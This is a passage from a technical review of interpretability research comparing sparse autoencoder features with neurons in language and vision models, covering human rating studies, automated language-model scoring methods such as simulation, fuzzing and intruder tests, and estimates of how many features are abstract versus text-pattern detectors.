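The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the results. They also noticed that raters tended to make the mistake of labeling a unit by its subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. This is a problem for using human labels to judge whether a unit is abstract, because people seem to look for a topic first and may write one down when a simpler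 property of the words explains the firing. The raters also scored each unit separately for "semantic complexity", which is closer to abstraction than anything in Jermyn's rubric, but the published table has only the interpretability scores.

Other studies from 2024 had more raters than Bricken and colleagues but compared SAEs with each other, not with neurons. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven people rated 192 from Google's Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which type of SAE each came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) also used five blinded raters, who saw examples from the whole activation range and found the features of three SAE designs about equally interpretable.

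The ratings also depended on judgement. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random features from each SAE, using the 20 strongest examples and the features' effects on the output. They warned that they had probably been overconfident about some features that were polysemantic, and had missed others whose meaning was too abstract to spot this way. If such misses are common, ratings like these understate how many features are abstract.

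### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

All of these comparisons with neurons used tiny models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling to customers. They said the earlier one-layer model's features reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world, and they expected a larger model to have more sophisticated features.

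Their SAEs worked on the residual stream halfway through the model, so the researchers compared features with neurons in the MLP layers before that point, which all add to the stream. A feature might simply copy one of these neurons, which would make the SAE unnecessary. To check, they took a random subset of the roughly one million features in their smallest dictionary and correlated each feature's activations with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they looked at some of the best matches, the feature and the neuron had almost nothing in common.

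A smaller replication supports the same conclusion. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their report, the outside researcher Neel Nanda described an SAE he had trained on another one-layer model. About 4 percent of the features' directions were each well explained by a single neuron, and another 4 percent by between two and ten neurons. The other 92 percent were spread over many neurons.

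*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is a remarkably high correlation. Its author simulated random activations, never got a correlation above 0.02, and concluded that features are far more closely related to individual neurons than chance would allow. But a neuron can have a correlation of 0.3 with a feature, far above chance, and still be a poor substitute for it. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000, and a neuron fires equally strongly on those tokens and on nine unrelated kinds of token that are just as rare. The correlation between them would be about √(1/10), or 0.31.

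A feature can differ from every neuron without being easier to understand, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* contains little human evidence on whether features are easier to understand than neurons. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and reported that the neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Features also scored better in a more formal comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, but another language model, Claude 3 Opus, did the scoring.

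The features and neurons in this comparison also come from different parts of the model. Templeton and colleagues took the features from the middle, partly because they expected to find abstract features there, and the neurons from the layers leading up to it. The studies of older models had found more surface patterns in early layers than in later ones, so some of the features' advantage may be due to depth. Comparing features and neurons from the same layer, as in the one-layer model, avoids this problem.

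The random samples also didn't test whether the features were abstract. The evidence for that came from features the researchers had picked out, including some that respond to the same subject in several languages. One of these is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the feature's median activation is on text irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates from a graph that the name fits fewer than 10 percent of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues had also found that features become less specific as their activation weakens, but had already argued, much as the earlier report had, that the strongest activations affect the model most.

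### A larger experiment, with images

The largest human comparison of features and neurons used images. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people online and collected 16,835 responses about ResNet50 and VGG16, two networks that classify photographs by the objects in them. The participants had no stake in the result, and there were enough of them to estimate the difference between features and neurons fairly precisely. Their answers may not apply to language models.

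The study did not use SAEs either. Its dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that approximates a table of activations A, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, as a product:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is a direction in the space of neurons, and each row of Z gives the strength of those directions in one image. No entry of D or Z may be negative, so directions can add but not cancel. Colin and colleagues preferred this method to an SAE because ReLU activations are never negative and because its results depend less on training settings than an SAE's do.

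For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activity on those images. They paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. If the neuron responds to several patterns, this direction should isolate the most common one. These directions mattered to the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

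Each participant saw only neurons or only directions. In each trial, a panel on the right showed nine images that strongly activated one neuron or direction, and a panel on the left showed nine that hardly activated it. Between them were two new images, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with the panel on the right. This is easy if the nine images on the right share an obvious pattern, but otherwise the participant may have to guess.

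Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this task, which they had adapted from earlier studies. If all the images on the left show monkeys and one of the two new images also shows a monkey, the participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a control, choosing the images on the left from the same categories as those on the right, or from the most closely related categories they could find. Participants could then no longer succeed just by sorting images by category. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

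| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and in ResNet50 the gap was larger with the control than without it. That makes it hard to explain the advantage by the flaw alone, but Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked.

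Because guessing gets half the answers right, the percentages understate the difference. If we assume that participants either recognise the pattern or guess, an accuracy of 85.1 percent means that they recognised it about 70 percent of the time, and 76.2 percent means about 52 percent. People could therefore make sense of the neurons in roughly half of the trials. This is much better than the median score of 0 in the one-layer language model would suggest, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The images were taken from each unit's strongest activations, where polysemantic units seem easiest to interpret, and choosing between two images is much easier than writing an interpretation.

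The size of the advantage also depends on details of the experiment. Colin and colleagues note that in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83.0 percent for ResNet50's neurons, using the same task and nearly the same neurons. That is about what the directions scored when Colin and colleagues used the original version of the task. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than comparisons between studies, but the two measurements of the neurons differ by 4.2 points, and the directions' advantage was only slightly larger than that in two of the three experiments.

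Superposition might explain why the gap was larger in ResNet50. Colin and colleagues measured how far each direction d, in a layer of p neurons, was concentrated on a few of them:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. The score is 1 if the direction coincides with a single neuron and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. With four neurons, a direction split equally between two of them has a score of about 0.59. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were less like individual neurons on average. This fits the idea that dictionaries help most where neurons are most mixed, but two networks are too few to establish it.

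The experiment measured what the researchers call visual coherence. A colour or texture that people can recognise counts for as much as a category such as "vehicle". Matching the categories shifts the test further towards appearance, because participants can no longer rely on what kind of thing the images show. Like the ratings of text, the results are evidence that dictionary units are more often about one thing than neurons are, but they don't show whether that thing is abstract. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which did apply SAEs to models that handle images, relied on a similar notion. It put 1,000 questions to online workers and found that an automatic score for monosemanticity agreed well with their judgements of which images are alike.

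Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of dictionaries grows in deeper layers. Accuracy for the dictionary directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For the neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests. The contrast is fairly clear in ResNet50, but chance could easily account for the smaller difference in VGG16. The imperfect control may also contribute, since sorting by category works best for units that respond to one class of object, and such units are more common in deep layers.

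Language models may not follow the same trend. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a language model did the scoring, and the advantage of features over other units shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer.

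## Having language models explain and score units, 2023 to 2026

People can rate a few hundred units, but even GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and the largest dictionaries have millions of features. So in 2023 researchers began using language models to describe each unit and test how well the description predicts its firing. This allowed much larger comparisons of features with neurons, but the scores depend heavily on which texts are used in the test.

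### Explain, simulate, correlate

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), the work of Steven Bills and colleagues. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. From such examples, marked with the neuron's activation on each token, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the explanation and some texts without activations, and predicted the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true activations t:

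r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here p̄ and t̄ are the averages. Suppose two neurons both have the explanation "legal terms", and the test text has six tokens.

| | the | judge | read | her | verdict | aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| True, neuron A | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| True, neuron B | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each row averages 3. Neuron A's score is 98 / √(110 × 92), or 0.97. Neuron B also fires on both legal terms, but it fires most strongly on "read", and its score is only 30 / √(110 × 72), or 0.34.

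Most real scores were lower still. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reanalysed the data and found an average of 0.15 over all the neurons. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, well under 1 percent of the total, scored at least 0.8, and found most of these not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

A low score can result from a problem with the neuron, the explanation or the simulator. Human-written explanations also scored poorly, so GPT-4's explanations were not the main problem. A further experiment suggests that the simulator was not the main problem either. The researchers started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain them, adjusted each direction to raise its correlation with the simulated activations, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.718 for the resulting directions,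 compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well, but few of them were neurons. Because the procedure optimized the directions for high scores, it gives no evidence that the model uses them.

### Errors in the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them in a sentence. They also collected text on which the neuron did fire and checked whether it fit the explanation. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit its explanation, and the explanation fit only 50 percent of the text on which the neuron fired. The neuron for "days of the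 week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

One of their examples shows how the original test can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score comes from only ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5 percent. The explanation could therefore get a perfect score nearly every time.

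Huang and colleagues found that the explanations poorly described which inputs activate the neurons, but their audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had said only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations imply. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model a sentence like "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value for another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way.

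### The first scores for features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied OpenAI's method to SAE features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M. In each layer, they scored 150 features against 150 directions of each of four other kinds: individual entries of the residual-stream vector, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The features scored far higher than all four in early layers, but by layer 4 the directions from independent component analysis scored about as well. The researchers suggested that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the explainer was not given.

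The entries of the residual stream scored no better than random directions in this experiment, as one would expect without a privileged basis. These entries are not neurons, so the evidence about neurons comes from the MLP layers, where the researchers reported mixed success. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but in some dictionaries more than half of the features were dead or too rare to score. An earlier post from the same project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), compared the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer with a dictionary of 2,048 features, and the features scored higher on average.

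The post also tested whether SAE features scored higher than neurons only because each feature has a learned offset, almost always negative, that sets weak activations to zero. Adding such an offset to the neurons raised their scores slightly at most, and features without the offset still scored higher than neurons. So the features' directions seem to account for much of the difference.

Among the first five features in layer 1, a feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for the number 5 scored 0.57, even though its explanation added that it fires weakly on some names and nouns. A feature for legal terms and court cases scored only 0.19. Five features are weak evidence of a pattern, but there is a general reason to expect one. An explanation that a unit fires on W lets a simulator predict its activations token by token, whereas an explanation that it fires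 on legal language doesn't specify which words in a contract activate it or how strongly. The correlation score may therefore favour text-pattern detectors over units for abstract concepts, whether they are features or neurons.

A good unit can also score low because its explanation is poor. In the earlier post, one feature scored 0.38 with the explanation that it fires on dollar signs in financial data. On a list of prices, its activation was 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", so "currency symbols" would have been more accurate and would probably have scored higher.

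### One score from two kinds of text

OpenAI's usual score uses both texts that strongly activate a unit and random texts, because a small random sample would rarely contain a strong activation. In the layer-2 residual stream, the combined score was misleading. The features in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scored higher than the stream's individual entries on each kind of text separately, but not on the two together.

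The reason was that some entries stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. Suppose an entry has values of 9, 7, 9, 7 on four tokens of a strongly activating text and 2, 0, 2, 0 on four tokens of a random one. A simulator that predicts 8 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second explains none of the variation within either text, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual values over all eight tokens is still 0.96.

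Cunningham and colleagues later recomputed their scores using only random texts. All the scores were much lower, as OpenAI had also found, but features still scored higher than other directions, especially in early layers. That ranking was therefore more reliable than any particular score.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting an activation for every token also takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 short texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. They then tested the description in several ways.

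In detection, a judge model reads the feature's description and five texts in random order, then decides whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, random guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. The researchers estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama as the judge would cost about $600 to $700 with either method, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

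The two tests can give very different scores. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B fires on words like "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". According to its description, it fires on verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. On fuzzing, the judge recognised the marked verbs and scored 0.90. On detection, it had to find texts that fit the description without any words marked. Verbs of this kind are very common, so it scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The description identified the kind of word but not the context in which the feature fires.

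Paulo and colleagues tried three other scores. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict the words of an active text. Embedding scoring converts the description and the texts into vectors and tests whether the active texts lie closer to the description than the other texts do. Intervention scoring turns the feature up while the model writes and tests whether this makes the description easier for a judge to infer from the output. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring. One such feature makes the model write about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, much as with the Llama neuron that promotes "John".

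To compare the scores with human judgment, the researchers had people rate how well descriptions of 81 features fit the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and just over 0.3 for the surprisal and embedding scores. These correlations are moderate at best, so machine scores are more useful for comparing large groups of units than for judging a single one.

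Neurons are at a disadvantage in yes-or-no tests because many are active on much ordinary text, while fewer than 60 of these SAEs' features are active on a typical token. Paulo and colleagues therefore counted a neuron as active only on tokens where it was among the 32, or the 256, most active neurons. The median scores were as follows.

| Model and units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
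| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Features with randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Making the neurons' activations sparser raised their scores, but the features still scored much higher in both models. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 comparison because the models are more than 100 times as large and the comparison partly adjusted for neurons being less sparse.

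However, the Llama neurons scored so close to chance that the procedure may be partly responsible. Earlier researchers had found recognisable patterns in many neurons, although often several per neuron. Llama's neurons are also gated, so their activations can be negative or positive. Ranking them by signed activation would ignore the negative activations, and ranking them by absolute size would mix the two, which would make a single description harder to write.

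The features of Gemma 2 9B scored lowest in the earliest layers and about equally well throughout the rest of the model, so the results don't repeat the decline with depth that Cunningham and colleagues saw. The two studies used different models, SAEs and scoring methods, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the contrast.

### How the choice of examples changes a score

In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 when the explainer was given only a feature's strongest activations and 0.77 when it was given examples from the whole range. The difference was much larger for some features. One had seemed to represent "the concept of a buffer" (a physical barrier, a chemical solution or a region of computer memory), and that description scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character.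 A description that covered these scored 0.95.

This feature's strongest activations suggest that it represents a fairly abstract idea of separating or protecting, but its full range of activations suggests that it responds largely to the letters "buff", like the neuron for "press" that Geva and colleagues found in 2020.

Sampling from the whole range of activations can also make a description worse. The explainer correctly described one feature as being about food, often leftovers, when it was given only the strongest activations, and that description scored 0.89. When it was given examples from the whole range, it produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and quantities, which scored 0.57. If weak activations are mostly noise, including them can obscure a real concept.

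The choice of inactive examples matters just as much. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only in passages about rivers, but be described as just "the word 'bank'". A test uses 100 active texts and 100 inactive ones. If the inactive texts are random, hardly any will contain "bank", and the judge can get all 200 answers right. If they are all about banks that lend money, the judge will wrongly accept every one, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. The test with random texts cannot show whether the feature detects the word or only one of its meanings, because either description would get full marks.

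Paulo and colleagues pointed out that a random inactive text is unlikely to contain even the word a feature fires on, because most features fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data. They proposed using texts that activate similar features instead, and noted earlier findings that many descriptions fail to distinguish a feature from similar ones. High scores on tests with random inactive texts are therefore weak evidence that features represent abstract concepts. Even dictionaries for models with random weights can score surprisingly high.

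A wrong or incomplete description of a rarely active unit can get a perfect score if the test contains no active examples. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing neither. In that case, a judge who reads the description "Socrates", or any other description of something rare, will predict that the feature never fires and get a perfect score.

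Choosing half of the examples from active texts, as Paulo and colleagues did, avoids this but doesn't fully expose the second meaning. If the 100 active texts are split equally between Socrates and Los Angeles, the judge gets the 50 about Los Angeles wrong and everything else right, for an accuracy of 75 percent, which is about the median detection score of the Gemma features. A typical score could therefore come from a feature with two unrelated meanings, only one of which appears in its description, but it could equally come from a feature with a single meaning that is hard to put into words.

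### Tests that need no description

All of these methods score a unit and its description together. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description by using an intruder test. The evaluator sees five short texts. Four activate the unit about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other units but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so it does not stand out. An evaluator who can't see what the four have in common will find the intruder 20 percent of the time by guessing.

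The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, and found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average. With texts from the strongest tenth of activations, they were right 78 percent of the time. A third of the features had scores above 80 percent, and one in seven had scores below 30 percent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. This is much closer agreement than Paulo and colleagues had found for fuzzing, partly because people and models now did exactly the same task. People mostly scored somewhat higher than the model, which is reassuring, since a model that relied on patterns too convoluted for people to see would have outscored them. The choice of model still matters, as Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 percent of intruders and its scores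 had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. For a quick version that compared the texts' vectors without a large language model, the correlation was 0.48.

On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Each person saw only three to five sets of texts per feature, so these figures are rough. Both this comparison and the larger one support using a good model in place of human evaluators, at least for the features of small models.

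However, a unit can do well on the intruder test even if it has more than one meaning. Suppose half of a feature's activations are on Socrates and half on Los Angeles, and the evaluator can recognise both subjects perfectly. The four active texts all share a subject one time in eight, and split evenly between the two subjects three times in eight. In both cases the intruder is the only text whose subject appears once, so the evaluator finds it. In the remaining half of cases, three active texts share one subject and the fourth has the other. The evaluator then has to guess between the fourth text and the intruder, and is right half the time. The overall accuracy is 75 percent, higher than the 65 percent average for real features. That average is good evidence that features are far from random, but it doesn't establish that most are monosemantic.

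Paulo and Belrose found a more direct sign that meanings vary within a feature. In another version of the test, all five texts activated the same feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature simply detects one thing, that text should be impossible to identify. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that most features cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

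Anthropic had used a different test without written descriptions, the sort eval, in its *Circuits Updates* (2024). The judge sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two units, then decides which unit is more likely to fire on another text. Guessing gets half the answers right. When the two units are chosen at random, the test is easy as long as the other texts that activate each unit resemble those that activate it most strongly. When the units are similar features, such as one for contracts and one for court judgments, the judge has to draw a finer distinction.

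A unit with several meanings fails the sort eval only if its strongest activations leave out some of those meanings. If the texts shown to the judge include both Socrates and Los Angeles, the judge can match a new text about either one and get a perfect score. The test mainly measures whether a unit's strongest activations are representative of the rest. It is useful for comparing features with neurons, as researchers later did, but it can count a unit as interpretable when most people would call it polysemantic.

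The same update describes a contrastive test that comes closer to testing for abstract concepts. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm, cognitive dissonance or the taste of coffee. The researchers look for features that fire on just one of the sentences, and the judge uses each feature's other examples to predict which one. Anthropic developed the test because features often fired on only one of two sentences that both fit their apparent meaning. A feature for flowers, for example, might fire on a description of one flower but not another.

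Anthropic chose its metrics by checking which candidates improved as the SAE's training loss fell, because its researchers already believed that a lower loss meant better features. This is a sensible way to find a metric with little noise, but it means the metrics' agreement with the loss is not independent evidence that a lower loss makes features more interpretable.

### Features that contribute most of the activation

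An average score for a dictionary usually counts every feature equally, although some are far more active than others. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang reported results for more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 of their features. They measured how dominant a feature is by its share of the total activation on each token:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

They averaged this share over many tokens and divided each dictionary's features into quarters, from most to least dominant. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often contributed 7.8 percent of all activation, though the dictionaries had thousands of features.

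To score each feature, the researchers gave a judge model a description of it and three texts with low, medium and high activation, then asked the model to order the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Because every question covers the whole range of activation, a rare feature cannot get a perfect score just because the judge predicts that it never fires. In a test on 80 artificial features, this method always scored the correct description above one that swapped the medium and high activations. Yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22 of the 80, because both descriptions agree about when the feature is active.

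The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference remained when the researchers compared features that fire equally often, and when they changed the explainer and the judge. It was largest for the top-k SAE and a variant called BatchTopK, at 5 to 6 points. Two other designs showed no significant difference. These results don't conflict with the earlier finding that strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones, because that finding is about activations within one feature, whereas dominance compares different features.

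An unweighted average therefore overstates the scores of the features that account for most of the activation, but the effect is modest. If the top quarter supplied 80 percent of the activation, weighting by activation would lower the overall average from 63.5 to 62.3 percent. For the BatchTopK SAEs, with the remaining 20 percent spread evenly over the other quarters, it would fall from 65.9 to 62.7 percent. Corrections of this size are unlikely to overturn a large advantage over neurons, but they could easily change the ranking of two similar SAE designs.

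Zhang and Wang also found more near-duplicates among the dominant features. They called two features redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per feature as the full dictionary. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, for instance, one feature fires on "the" and another mainly on possessives such as "whose". The two features fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, so someone reading their examples would see two separate features. But their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activity in a set of test prompts raised the probability of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount. A judge who scores one feature at a time could give both high marks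 without noticing that they have much the same effect.

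## How many features are themselves text-pattern detectors

The high scores of SAE features don't show whether the features are abstract or whether many of them track particular words, as the early neurons did. Both kinds clearly exist, but estimating how many there are of each is much harder.

### Features that follow a subject across languages

The best evidence for abstract features comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. Their feature for the bridge fired strongly on every version, with a higher average activation than any other feature. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. A text pattern cannot explain this, because the Chinese and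 Greek sentences share no spelling and a photograph is not text.

Another feature fires on errors in computer code. The researchers first noticed it on a misspelled Python variable name, "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions. It also fires on division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times, neither of which resembles a misspelling. When the researchers held the feature at a large negative value, the model predicted what the faulty code would have printed without the error.

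A third feature, for addition, fires on the name "bar" when the program defines bar as a function that adds two numbers, but not when bar multiplies them. If bar only calls another function, the feature fires when that function adds. The name is the same in every case, so the feature must depend on what the name refers to.

These examples show that abstract features exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the examples. The researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, because that requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, which is hard to produce.

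### Features for words, phrases and letters

Some features of the one-layer model from 2023 activate on only one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "the" in biology. The mathematics feature falls somewhere between a concept and a text pattern, because it depends on the subject but doesn't activate on any other word of a proof.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested directly how well text patterns explain features. They trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. To explain a feature, they took up to 16 texts on which it fired and cut each to the shortest ending that still produced at least half the original activation. They then replaced the tokens in that ending one at a time to see which mattered. This produced a set of n-grams, some with gaps that any token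 could fill.

If a set of n-grams predicts a feature's firing with high precision and high recall, the feature is effectively a text-pattern detector. The n-grams had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, but only 0.06 and 0.05 for another. The second feature may be abstract, or it may follow a text pattern too varied for 16 examples to reveal. In GPT-2 small, n-grams generally predicted firing best for dictionaries with many features in total and few active at once. This counts slightly against the hope that larger and sparser dictionaries bring features closer to abstract concepts.

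Gao and colleagues also mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well on OpenAI's original test even though it is too broad. A more careful explanation would make the feature look more like an n-gram detector.

Some features promote or suppress next tokens according to their first character. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, dense or not, they listed the 100 next tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, then picked out the features with at least 90 tokens on one list that begin with the same character. The last layer had 114 such features, and the 21 that were dense made up a fifth of all the dense features in that layer.

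One such feature concerns tokens that begin with R and is active on 16 percent of all text. A narrower one concerns "br" and is active on 0.6 percent. These features do correspond to human categories, since anyone can recognize a word beginning with R, but the categories are based on spelling. Someone who read only the texts that activate the features might easily miss the spelling pattern, as with the Llama neuron that promotes "John".

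Other dense features fit neither description. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that point in opposite directions and seem to mark whichever topics are current. In one text, one feature of a pair fired on facts about casinos and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two fired on healthcare and on a press conference. When the researchers turned up one feature of such a pair while the model was writing, a judge could usually recognise the topic from examples in the same text. For the pair above, the judge answered "unclear" 4 percent of the time with examples from the same text and 71 percent of the time with examples from other texts. These features follow meaning, but apparently not the same meaning in every text.

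### Two counts with very different results

In 2026, two groups tried to estimate how common each kind of feature is. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on retrieval models, language models that turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can compare them. They treated each SAE's 32,768 features as words in BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

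This raised the average ranking score of Contriever, an older retrieval model, from 0.415 to 0.474 over a standard set of benchmarks. On the LIMIT test, the share of right documents that Contriever found in its top 20 results rose from 3 to 51 percent, compared with 95 percent for plain word matching. The features evidently preserve much information about exact words. Their frequencies also resemble those of words in a natural vocabulary, with a few very common features and many rare ones.

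A feature can be as frequent as a word without representing one, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort all the features into three groups. About a third were lexical, such as one for "bridge" that fires on both "Covered Bridge" and "Mount Hope Bridge". About 10 percent had a narrow meaning, such as one that fires on both "buy" and "purchase". The rest were broad topics, such as one that covers "prehistoric times" and "ancient Egyptians". The researchers reviewed 500 of the labels and agreed with all of them.

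Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, found a much lower share of abstract features. They randomly sampled 1,000 of the 65,536 features in an SAE dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model. For each feature, a judge model read ten strongly activating texts from different documents, without knowing what kind of SAE the feature came from. A feature passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern. Of the 1,000 features, 172 (17.2 percent) passed.

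The other 83 percent are not all text-pattern detectors, because a feature also failed if its texts had nothing recognisable in common. The two counts were also based on different standards. Gemini had three groups to choose from and no evident option for "none of these", and retrieval models are trained to bring together texts on the same subject. The lower figure is probably the better guide for an ordinary language model, though it comes from one layer of one model and one judge's view of when a surface rule is sufficient.

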